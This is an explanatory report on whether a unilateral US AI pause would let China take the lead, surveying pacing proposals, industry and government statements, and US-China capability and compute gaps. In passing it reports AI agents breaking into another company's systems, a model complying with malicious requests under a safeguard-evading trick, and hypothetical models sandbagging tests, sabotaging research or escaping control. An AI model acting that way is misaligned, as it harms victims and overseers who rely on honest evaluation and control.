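# Would a US AI pause hand the lead to China, and what happens to unused compute if a pause ends early?

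## What a pause is, and who is arguing about one

An AI pause is a temporary halt to work that makes the most capable AI systems more capable. People can still use existing models during a pause. Campaigners and academics have argued for one since 2023. AI company leaders joined the debate in the second half of 2026, though they mostly ask for a slowdown. The main objection in the United States is that China would continue development and take the lead. Another objection is that chips would accumulate during the pause (a "compute overhang"), and AI progress might jump once it ended.

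Both objections depend on a few terms. The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time, including unreleased ones. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI systems. A company can use its compute in three ways. It can serve customers by running a finished model to answer their requests, which is called inference. It can do capability research, which includes training new models, running the many smaller experiments that come before a big training run, and running the AI agents that now write much of the code for both. Or it can do safety research, such as testing models for deception or working out how one model might monitor another. Much of the same hardware can do all three, so a rule on how companies use compute could slow research while leaving them most of their income.

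Capability also rises in two ways: more compute lets a company train a bigger model on more data, and better algorithms let it get the same result from fewer chips. These gains multiply, so a company that doubles its chips and halves the compute needed for a given result has in effect four times as much compute for its next model. The difference matters for a pause because inspectors can count chips, whereas an algorithm is an idea that rivals can copy and researchers can improve on paper, at least until someone has to test it at scale. Chinese labs, which cannot freely buy the best American chips, have worked hard on algorithms. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, cites a Fortune report that they have made parts of the attention mechanism, which relates the words in a text to one another, more efficient.

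News reports tend to use "pause", "slowdown" and "delay" interchangeably. In a full pause, labs stop advancing frontier capability, both internally and in public releases. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier research without stopping it. A release delay only keeps a finished model from the public. The company can still use that model internally and train its successor, so the delay may not slow capability progress at all.

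Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took both of the measures short of a pause in 2026. It delayed the release of its Mythos model from February to June, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches. In November it announced that it had moved the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January. That counts as pacing, because the research itself happens later.

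A pause can be unilateral, with the United States stopping alone, or mutual, with China stopping too. Nearly all of the debate about China concerns a unilateral pause.

### Four ways to slow American labs

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, lists four rules that the US government could impose on American companies. The group, best known for its forecasts of AI development, put the list together in about a week and calls it tentative. It uses "pacing" for all four rules, including a full pause. It recommends that the government start with the simplest rule and work up, choosing either the second or the third but not both. The later rules target the danger more directly, but compliance with them is harder to check.

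**A temporary pause.** Companies would stop improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce this by requiring them to use all their compute to serve outside customers and leave any spare chips idle. An auditor would then only have to look for chips doing anything else. The rule would still have small gaps. Companies might generate training data and store it for later, and their engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models. But nobody could train a new frontier model. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until the government has a rule ready that allows training to resume.

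Under **minimum compute shares**, each company would use at least, say, 70% of its compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Auditors would first check that the customers are real. A lab could evade the limit by paying a friendly outside firm to generate training data with the lab's models and then buying the data back, or by training on logs of its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban both practices and place auditors inside the companies with roughly the access of a privileged employee, supported by staff interviews and whistleblower protections.

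The safety share is harder to check, because most research probably serves both safety and capability, and the company knows far more about it than any inspector. The group therefore proposes that companies publish the code and results from their safety compute, with limited exceptions, so that nobody has to judge which research counts as safety. A company that used that share for capability research would pay for all of it and give the findings to its competitors. The idea is clever, but the group concedes a drawback. No company will want to run its best production code in experiments it has to publish, so the safety work may become less relevant to the models that matter most. The group would therefore start with a share of about 5% and raise it once the arrangement was producing safety results without much capability progress.

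The regulator would also have to measure capability to find out whether the shares were slowing progress. The group suggests using a single score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, and adding some private tests that companies cannot prepare for. A company might train its models to do badly on the tests, but the group thinks auditors could catch this, for instance by fine-tuning the models on the tested tasks to reveal their full ability.

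**A lag on the models used for AI research** would let companies train what they liked, but for AI research they could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then often get a model before the lab's own researchers could use it in their work. The lag would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to its own ends. If AI turns out not to speed up AI research much, the rule would do little to slow companies down, so people who doubt the speedup have less reason to object. An auditor would have to observe what each model is doing and judge whether it counts as AI research. That is much less clear-cut than counting chips, and every exemption for testing or safety work blurs the line further.

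This type of rule has since gone furthest in practice, though in a weak form. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged Congress in November 2026 to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, about a twentieth of the AI Futures Project's figure. The wait doesn't apply to safety work, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work.

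Under a **cap on assessed risk**, the government would set a maximum level of danger and let companies move as fast as they could while staying under it. The regulator could not observe the danger directly, so several outside assessors with employee-level access to each company would each estimate the chance of catastrophe over a coming period, and the regulator would take a weighted average of their estimates.

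The AI Futures Project gives an example about the takeoff period, the time from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in nearly all cognitive work. Suppose that at full speed this period would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance that AI systems take control irreversibly, and that regulation could lower that chance to about 40% while the US stayed ahead of China. The group says that, with three frontier companies, this allows each of them a risk of roughly 1% a month. That is about right for 18 months, since three companies make 54 company-months and 1 − 0.99^54 is about 42%. But the rule is meant to lengthen the period. Over 30 months, a 1% cap would let the total risk climb to about 60%, and keeping it at 40% would take a cap of just under 0.6%. The group notes that even 1% a month is enormous compared with the standard for aircraft, where US regulators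 tolerate a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight-hours.

The case for a risk cap is that it rewards the right behaviour. A company that caught its model tampering with the next one would have a reason to withdraw it, whereas under fixed compute shares it could carry on as long as it kept to its percentages. Fixed shares also gain most of their extra time early in the takeoff period, when the group thinks time is least valuable. The drawback of a risk cap is that it depends entirely on the assessors' judgment. Companies would pressure them, and a hostile government could use them to punish a firm it disliked, which is harder to do with a percentage that applies to everybody.

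### The public dispute

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The major labs carried on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks they were right to, because nobody could have used the time well. He argues that there was little to study in the models of 2023, which could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He thinks there is a lot to study in the models of 2026.

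The next big letter came from inside the industry on 28 July 2026, when more than a thousand employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause, and says the signatories believe no company or country can slow things down alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters the next day that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*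 (2026).

By September the tone was more urgent. OpenAI had paused parts of its own development after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, a passage that Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend.)

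Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents might do with greater abilities. He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented this. Third, the democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify them. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

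Kumari reports that Amodei accepts that, under his proposal, the democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed more. To widen the lead, he wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and better protection against the theft of models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wants measures against unauthorised distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

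The US government refused within days. President Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, adding that "whoever wins AI, wins" (TechRadar, *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*). On 15 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium, saying that the country would lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted labs to answer for what they build, but he too stressed staying ahead. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports Johnson's and Bessent's statements. The moratorium Johnson rejected is a full pause, which Amodei had not proposed.

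China responded on 14 September, when foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun described the talk of a slowdown as fearmongering that would "serve no one's interests" and called for the open and inclusive development of AI. Beijing also spoke of a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar. In these remarks, Guo did not say whether China would slow its own AI development. The commentators in Qi's article for the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, were blunter. One of them, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, told Qi that American firms wanted everyone else to slow down while they kept running. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) gave Ma's suspicion some support in November by reporting one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

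Later in 2026, the companies gave more detail and Congress applied more pressure, while the White House set up a hotline with China for AI incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation, including the waiting period before companies use a new model to build the next. The Business Times reports that he also wants the government to have the power to halt work on a model that has become too hard to contain. That power would apply to one model at one company, and he still rejects a general halt. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling Anthropic's own delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" among companies that are seldom more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches replies that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date.

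Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. The Business Times judged that the Democrats' sweeping victories in the midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely. Some members of Congress want to go much further than the companies. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

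Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and his first reason is that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads this as an objection to an American pause that China does not join. He would like Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Mowshowitz presumes he would not, because Amodei's two other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would still apply if China paused too.

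## The argument that a US pause would hand China the lead

When Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, he is giving the short form of a longer argument. Politicians make it shorter still. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if America paused for the sake of safety, Americans could find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, has said that if the US falls behind China on AI, it will fall behind everywhere. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, quote both men in a critique of this way of thinking. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

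1. The US lead over China in AI is small.
2. China would not slow down if the US did.
3. China would therefore catch up with the US during a pause, and pass it.
4. Being passed would do grave harm, or would be hard to reverse.
5. That harm outweighs whatever safety the pause would gain.

If all five premises hold, the US should not pause on its own. Premises 1 to 3 are predictions about AI progress, which measurement can partly settle. Premises 4 and 5 are about how bad different futures would be, and people disagree about them even when they agree on every benchmark.

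### Whether China would catch up and pass

People who call the lead small usually measure it in months. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, puts the best American systems at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, gave a House committee a similar figure. To settle how large the lead is, evaluators would have to test both countries' best models, including those that American labs have finished but not released, and decide whether months are the right unit. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a few months of research. If he is right, the US could lose its lead of a few months and still have the compute to regain it.

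Amodei once told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that the warning about China jumping ahead if America slows itself down is "absolutely correct". Nobody has tested this, because the US has never held its labs back by law. The indirect evidence mostly favours him. The Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed in September said that Americans on both sides of the debate over slowing down have the same aim of containing China. People who believe that are unlikely to slow down in response to an American slowdown. Better evidence would be what Chinese labs do with their budgets and training schedules when an American lab holds something back.

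Chinese labs might also slow down without meaning to. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the cycling term "drafting" for the ways a follower gains from being behind a leader: training on the leader's outputs, copying methods the leader has proved, buying last year's training data at a discount, and stealing secrets. If American labs stopped producing new models, Chinese labs would have less to draft behind and could progress more slowly even if they tried as hard as before. The article concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think.

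This matters most for premise 3, which treats catching up with the US and passing it as the same thing. Chinese labs could catch up with paused US labs partly by copying them, but to pass them they would have to advance the frontier themselves, with fewer chips and nobody to follow. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on how much of China's progress comes from following the leader, how much compute its labs can get, and how long the pause lasts.

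In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian finds that China's talent, electricity and data would make little difference during a slowdown, though some people expect them to put China ahead anyway. Of 100 Chinese-born or Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power can't make up for missing chips. Chinese and American labs also pre-train largely on the same internet data, most of it Western. Qian's argument is convincing for a slowdown lasting months, but less so for an open-ended halt, because China is also trying to make its own chips, an effort Chan compares to the Manhattan Project.

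### Whether a lead of months could become decisive

The most alarming version of premise 4 relies on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined this as a technological and general superiority great enough for its holder to "achieve complete world domination". Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates four claims that advocates of racing tend to treat as one, though a person can accept any of them and reject the next. The claims are that AI could give a superpower such an advantage, that it would be good for the US to have it, that the US could get it soon enough to justify the investment, and that racing for it would be the best American strategy even after China and others had reacted.

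The usual reason given for why a lead of a few months could be decisive is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems and each generation speeds up the next. If the amount of research a country's AI can do doubles every year, a country six months ahead has about 1.4 times its rival's research capacity. If it doubles every month, the same lead gives the country 64 times its rival's capacity. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that if American models became superintelligent before Chinese ones did, China's advantage in humanoid robots and drones would no longer look impressive. People fear that a pause would lead to the same situation with the countries swapped.

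Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, doubt that growth would be that fast. Technologies usually show diminishing returns, and AI's scaling laws are log-linear, meaning that each further step in performance requires multiplying the compute. They expect shortages of hardware and electricity to eventually determine the pace, and they think a follower would soon catch up once its own systems began improving themselves. But self-improvement alone wouldn't close the gap. In the example above, a follower that starts the same process six months later remains 64 times behind for as long as both keep doubling every month, and it catches up only when the leader's growth levels off. The important question is whether the leader could do something irreversible before then, and nobody knows the answer. Amodei's report that AI has been speeding up its own development since the summer of 2026 counts somewhat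 against the professors' doubts, though it doesn't show how far the speedup will go.

Even a huge technological gap might not allow one country to dominate another. Mateusz points out that the US failed to impose its will on Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, all far weaker than China. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems aren't connected to networks that an AI could attack. The US also has a nuclear deterrent, so China would face the same obstacle if it took the lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the US can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a marginal advantage in one frontier model would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances also count. He finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated".

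If AI could deliver domination, racing to build it would carry another danger. Mateusz cites *The Manhattan Trap*, a report by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, which argues that the assumptions behind the race also imply its worst risks. A country that expects its rival to gain total power within months has a reason to attack first, and that reason grows stronger the more decisive it expects the rival's advantage to be.

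### Harm short of domination

A Chinese lead could do serious damage even without giving Beijing control of the world, and this weaker version of premise 4 is easier to defend. In January 2026 Amodei called China the country most likely to surpass the US in AI, and added that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). His company's 2028 paper argues that repression has always needed many people to carry it out, and that powerful AI could remove that limit. It also argues that an army could deploy a new model's abilities within weeks, and that better models would speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI could spread to other fields. According to the paper, if a Chinese lab had been first to build something like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own,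 the Chinese Communist Party would have had it before American defenders did.

The essay *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that "authoritarian" describes how a country treats its own people and doesn't make it a threat to others. It notes that Amodei himself concedes the Chinese people are the most likely victims. This is a fair reply to anyone whose only argument is that China is authoritarian, but it doesn't address the other conduct Anthropic lists, such as hacking foreign companies and government agencies and selling surveillance technology to other autocrats.

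Anthropic sets out two scenarios for 2028, by when it expects transformative AI to have arrived. In the good one, the US has tightened its chip controls, stopped most unauthorised distillation and adopted AI quickly at home. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. Democracies use that time to write the rules, and Beijing has more reason to cooperate on safety. In the bad one, the US has left loopholes open, so Chinese labs train on smuggled or rented American chips and copy American models. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres across the Global South, and China's army and hackers adopt near-frontier AI faster than their American counterparts.

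The paper's introduction says that China might overtake America in the bad scenario. But in the detailed version of that scenario, Chinese models are still a few months behind, and the damage comes from how widely China uses them. Neither scenario includes a pause. They differ in export controls, distillation and adoption, so the paper argues for policies in those areas but provides little evidence about what a pause would do. Anthropic also competes with the labs it wants to restrict, which is a reason to check its forecasts against other people's.

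Anthropic says that the competition has no finish line, and Arbel and Tokson object to the word "race" mainly for that reason. The race to the Moon ended when someone planted a flag, but a lead in AI is temporary because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, but they think those depend more on factories and craft knowledge than AI models do. They conclude that an American lead is worth having, as it would be in any other big industry, but that it doesn't justify skipping the usual weighing of costs and benefits.

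If leaks erode any lead, then falling behind is also temporary, and premise 4 is much weaker. But this assumes that China would leak as much while leading as the US has. Chinese labs have published a lot, often including the models themselves, but Anthropic says these labs now seem to be keeping their best models private. The Chinese government would have more reason to insist on this secrecy if it thought China was winning.

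The lack of a finish line can also be an argument for never falling behind. In *AI Race*, a response to the 2023 pause letter, Prasad and Welch compare AI to the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Neither navy could win for good, so each had to avoid being the weaker one at any moment. They worry that if China drew level with the US but didn't expect to stay level, Xi Jinping might feel he had to move on Taiwan now or never. A war couldn't be undone, even if the US later regained its lead. But their historical examples can also be used to argue against a growing American lead. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders thought their position would only get worse, and a China facing the large and growing lead that Anthropic recommends might reason the same way.

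### What Chinese policy aims at

How much harm a Chinese lead would do depends partly on what China wants from AI. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that improves factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. He said they are not trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most mental work. The national plan of 2017 and the newer "AI Plus" initiative both have that practical purpose, and the latest five-year plan makes robotics a major priority. Alexander, relying mostly on personal conversations, similarly believes that China accepts its models will be one or two years behind and plans to win by using them more widely. Mateusz reports that a US congressional commission called in its annual report for a Manhattan Project to build AGI, but that the journalist Garrison Lovely found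 no evidence in the report that the Chinese government was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

This makes Beijing less likely to treat an American pause as its chance to race to superintelligence, but doesn't rule it out. Chan notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI and that the Chinese military has long wanted AI for attack as well as defence. Companies train the models, and a government can change its plans quickly once it sees an opportunity.

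A pause would also do less damage if the competition is over how widely AI is used, because American hospitals, factories and armed forces could keep adopting existing models while research stopped. Qian describes the opposing worry that the US is clearly ahead only at the frontier, and that China would win everywhere else if the US gave up the frontier. That would require China to be so much better at using AI that the US would fall behind even with equally good models. Most of the evidence for this is plans and targets, which Qian thinks Americans often mistake for achievements.

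### Comparing a lost lead with lost control

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth stated premise 5 plainly when he ordered the military to adopt AI, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Ranking the risks this way requires some estimate of both.

A simple model shows what the estimate has to include. Suppose the US keeps its lead if it doesn't pause, and that its AI then escapes human control with probability *p*. A pause lowers this to *s*, but with probability *q* China takes the lead. A Chinese-led frontier escapes control with probability *c*. If it stays under control, the world still suffers a harm *h*, measured as a fraction of the harm from losing control altogether. The pause is then the better choice if

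(1 − *q*) × *s* + *q* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *h*) < *p*

In an example with invented numbers, *p* is 30%, the pause halves it to 15%, *c* is 40%, and a controlled Chinese lead is half as bad as losing control. The pause is then worth it if the chance of losing the lead is below about 27%. That limit rises to about 48% if a controlled Chinese lead is only a tenth as bad as losing control, and falls to about 18% if it is just as bad. If the pause lowers the risk only from 30% to 25% and the other numbers keep their original values, the limit is about 11%.

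People disagree about almost all of these numbers, including how much a given delay would improve safety. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks reducing the risk that much would take many years, far longer than the US lead. He therefore thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). If he is right, a short unilateral pause gains little by itself, which supports premise 5, but racing ahead is also very dangerous.

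Hegseth's ranking is easiest to defend if *p* is close to zero. An AI that escapes human control endangers everyone, whichever country built it, so winning the race doesn't remove the risk. Mateusz quotes a passage that calls this a "suicide race" because both countries lose massively if either wins. Arbel and Tokson compare deploying a superintelligence that nobody can align to stockpiling nuclear weapons before working out how to prevent accidental detonation.

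But the same point can favour staying ahead if Chinese labs are less careful than American ones, and Anthropic offers some evidence that they are. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These tests are about misuse, though, and a model that refuses to help criminals could still deceive its developers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also came from an American company. The tests support a gap between *c* and *p* but don't measure its size.

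Anthropic also argues that a close race makes everyone less safe, because companies feel pressure to release models early and governments are afraid to regulate. A large lead relieves that pressure only if the leader is willing to give up some of it. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the US had to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent excuse.

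### What the argument leaves open

Even if all five premises are true, they rule out only a unilateral pause long enough for China to pass the US. A mutual pause makes premise 2 false by definition, and the difficulty is then whether each country can check on the other. Most campaigners want a mutual pause. Alexander quotes the campaign group PauseAI as saying it is mainly asking for an international treaty that China would also have to sign. With limited pacing, premise 3 is false as long as the US slows down by less than its lead. Amodei relies on this when he rejects a pause and supports pacing.

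A short unilateral pause could also be a step towards a mutual one. Lifland wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume research and go as slowly as it could without losing. The plan depends on the US noticing in time that the talks have failed, and on China seeing the pause as a sincere offer. The experts in Qi's article don't give much reason to expect China to see it that way.

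Opponents of regulation often use the China argument against rules that are much weaker than any pause. Alexander estimated how much such rules would reduce the US lead. He started from a US compute advantage of about 10 to 1, which he takes to be worth one to two years. The main safety bills of 2025, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, call for the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run such tests, spend perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year by his estimate, so he allowed $25 million for a company doing the work itself. That is 0.1% of the $25 billion or more it would cost to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total nearer to 1%. He added another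 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and location checks on chips. The combined 2% would shrink the US advantage to about 9.8 to 1.

The arithmetic is right, and a 2% rise in cost would set the US back by only three to six days, assuming that ten times the compute is worth one to two years and that each doubling buys the same amount of time. The training cost is a guess, but if it were a tenth as high, the tests themselves would still be only 1% of the total. Alexander also considers what would happen if he were wrong by a factor of ten and there were ten such burdens. Training costs would then double and the US would lose roughly four to seven months, which could be most of its lead. He answers that chip exports matter more, since selling China advanced chips could cut the American advantage to about 2 to 1.

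The weak step in Alexander's argument is treating delay as a percentage of the training cost. A company can make up for an added cost by buying more chips, but money can't recover a month spent waiting. This distinction mattered little for the legislation Alexander was assessing, but it matters a lot for the waiting period that Amodei proposed a year later. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Those are middle values from a model with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Even so, two months is at least ten times the delay implied by Alexander's figures. His estimate is good evidence that disclosure and testing rules won't lose the race, but defending a waiting period or a pause requires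 a different calculation.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that safety rules might even help the US against China. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and tracking chips for safety reasons would also make them harder to smuggle. Alexander gives no figures for these benefits, but they wouldn't have to be large to outweigh a delay of a few days. He worries more about laws like Colorado's, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess it for discrimination every year. That kind of rule discourages people from using AI at all, and he expects China to compete hardest on getting AI widely used.

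## How far ahead the US is, and how much China gains by following

People measure the American lead in two ways, although the argument that a pause would hand China the lead treats it as a single number. Some count the months between American and Chinese models of similar capability, and most of them put China four to nine months behind. Others count chips and find that the US has roughly 9 to 16 times as much compute. China is less far behind than its chip supply would suggest, and the usual explanation is that its labs gain a lot from following American ones.

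### The gap in capability

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes two meanings of "months behind". The raw lead is how many months ago the leader reached the follower's present level. Catch-up time is how many months the follower would need to reach the leader's present level. Catch-up time matters more if the leader is about to stop, but estimating it requires forecasting the follower's chips, talent and methods. Published figures are therefore nearly always raw leads, as are the ones below.

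Epoch AI scores models on its Capabilities Index and measures how long Chinese models take to match the scores of American models. Since 2023, every model at the frontier has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The gap varies a lot around that average. In July 2025 Alibaba released a Qwen3 model that scored 145.3. American models had scored 144.0 in March and 146.8 in April, so Alibaba was three to four months behind. Models that Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek released between September and December scored about the same as the July model, so by this measure the gap had grown to about eight months by the end of the year. Any single comparison could be off by three months, because Epoch gives the July model a margin of about three points either way and the American frontier was rising by about a point a month.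 A more recent comparison is close to the average. Epoch put GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed frontier models on cybersecurity tasks alone. According to Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, a Swedish news report, some tests were single tasks, such as finding a security flaw or analysing encryption, and others required the model to carry out a longer attack on its own. NDTV reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the institute had put the gap at six to ten months.

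Shortly before the institute published these results, Moonshot presented Kimi K3 and claimed it was comparable to the best American models. A joint US and British government assessment found it closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Chris McGuire in a Council on Foreign Relations discussion. These results cover only one field and only models that Chinese labs have given away.

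Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, gives by far the smallest gap. The 2026 edition uses ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points, and ByteDance's best model had 1,464. The Next Web (2026) describes this as a gap of 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in May 2023. Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune that China had nearly closed the gap.

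The percentage is misleading, though, because it is 39 points divided by 1,464, and Arena's scale has no natural zero. If the website added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the gap would fall to 1.6% without any model changing. The figures for 2023 are differences in benchmark scores, which are a different kind of quantity. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point gap means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. That modest preference can't be converted into a lead in months, and a model can please people in conversation while being well behind at running a long software project.

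Measurements in months have their own bias because they mostly rely on model release dates. ChinaTalk points out that OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026, for example, so measuring by release date credits the US with that capability four months late. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to Epoch's seven. The addition is a personal estimate, and it would shrink if Chinese labs also began holding back finished models.

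### The gap in compute

Parrack's ratio of 9 to 1 covers all the AI compute in the two countries. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants tighter chip controls, gives a similar national figure of about 10 to 1. ChinaTalk also reports an IFP estimate of about 16 to 1, which compares only the top labs and includes chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* uses 16 to 1 for the two countries as a whole, which doesn't match the other national figures and may be a mix-up.

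The compute ratio between labs can differ from the ratio between countries because labs don't use all of a country's chips. Suppose the US has 90 units of compute and China has 10, a ratio of 9 to 1. If the top American labs together use half of the US total and the top Chinese labs use 28% of China's, the labs' ratio is 45 to 2.8, or about 16 to 1. If China's compute were more concentrated than America's, the ratio between individual labs would be lower than 9 to 1. For example, an American lab with a fifth of US compute would have 18 units and a Chinese lab with half of China's would have 5, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. These shares are invented, but Parrack's estimate for one leading American lab against a Chinese counterpart is about 3.5 to 1.

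The ratios of 16 to 1 and 3.5 to 1 seem incompatible for today's labs, because both could be right only if the US had four or five times as many top labs as China, which it doesn't. Parrack may have chosen a cautious figure to allow for China pooling its chips while American companies keep competing, an objection he discusses. In an older forecast, the AI Futures Project assumed that China would pool almost all of its compute by 2027 and the US hardly any, and still predicted that the US would be ahead.

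More compute speeds up research, but less than proportionally, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. If this square-root rule held for larger ratios, 16 times the compute would make research four times as fast.

### Export controls and Chinese chips

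The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it and its allies restrict sales of the machines that make them. IFP estimates that the US produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China. But China has access to about a tenth as much computing power as the US, far more than it could have built alone. IFP lists four ways Chinese companies get the rest. The US has approved some sales, including those of Nvidia's H200 chip, and smugglers bring in chips that it hasn't approved. Foundries such as TSMC and Samsung can make chips for companies in third countries that may be fronts for Chinese buyers. Chinese labs can also rent American chips in data centres abroad.

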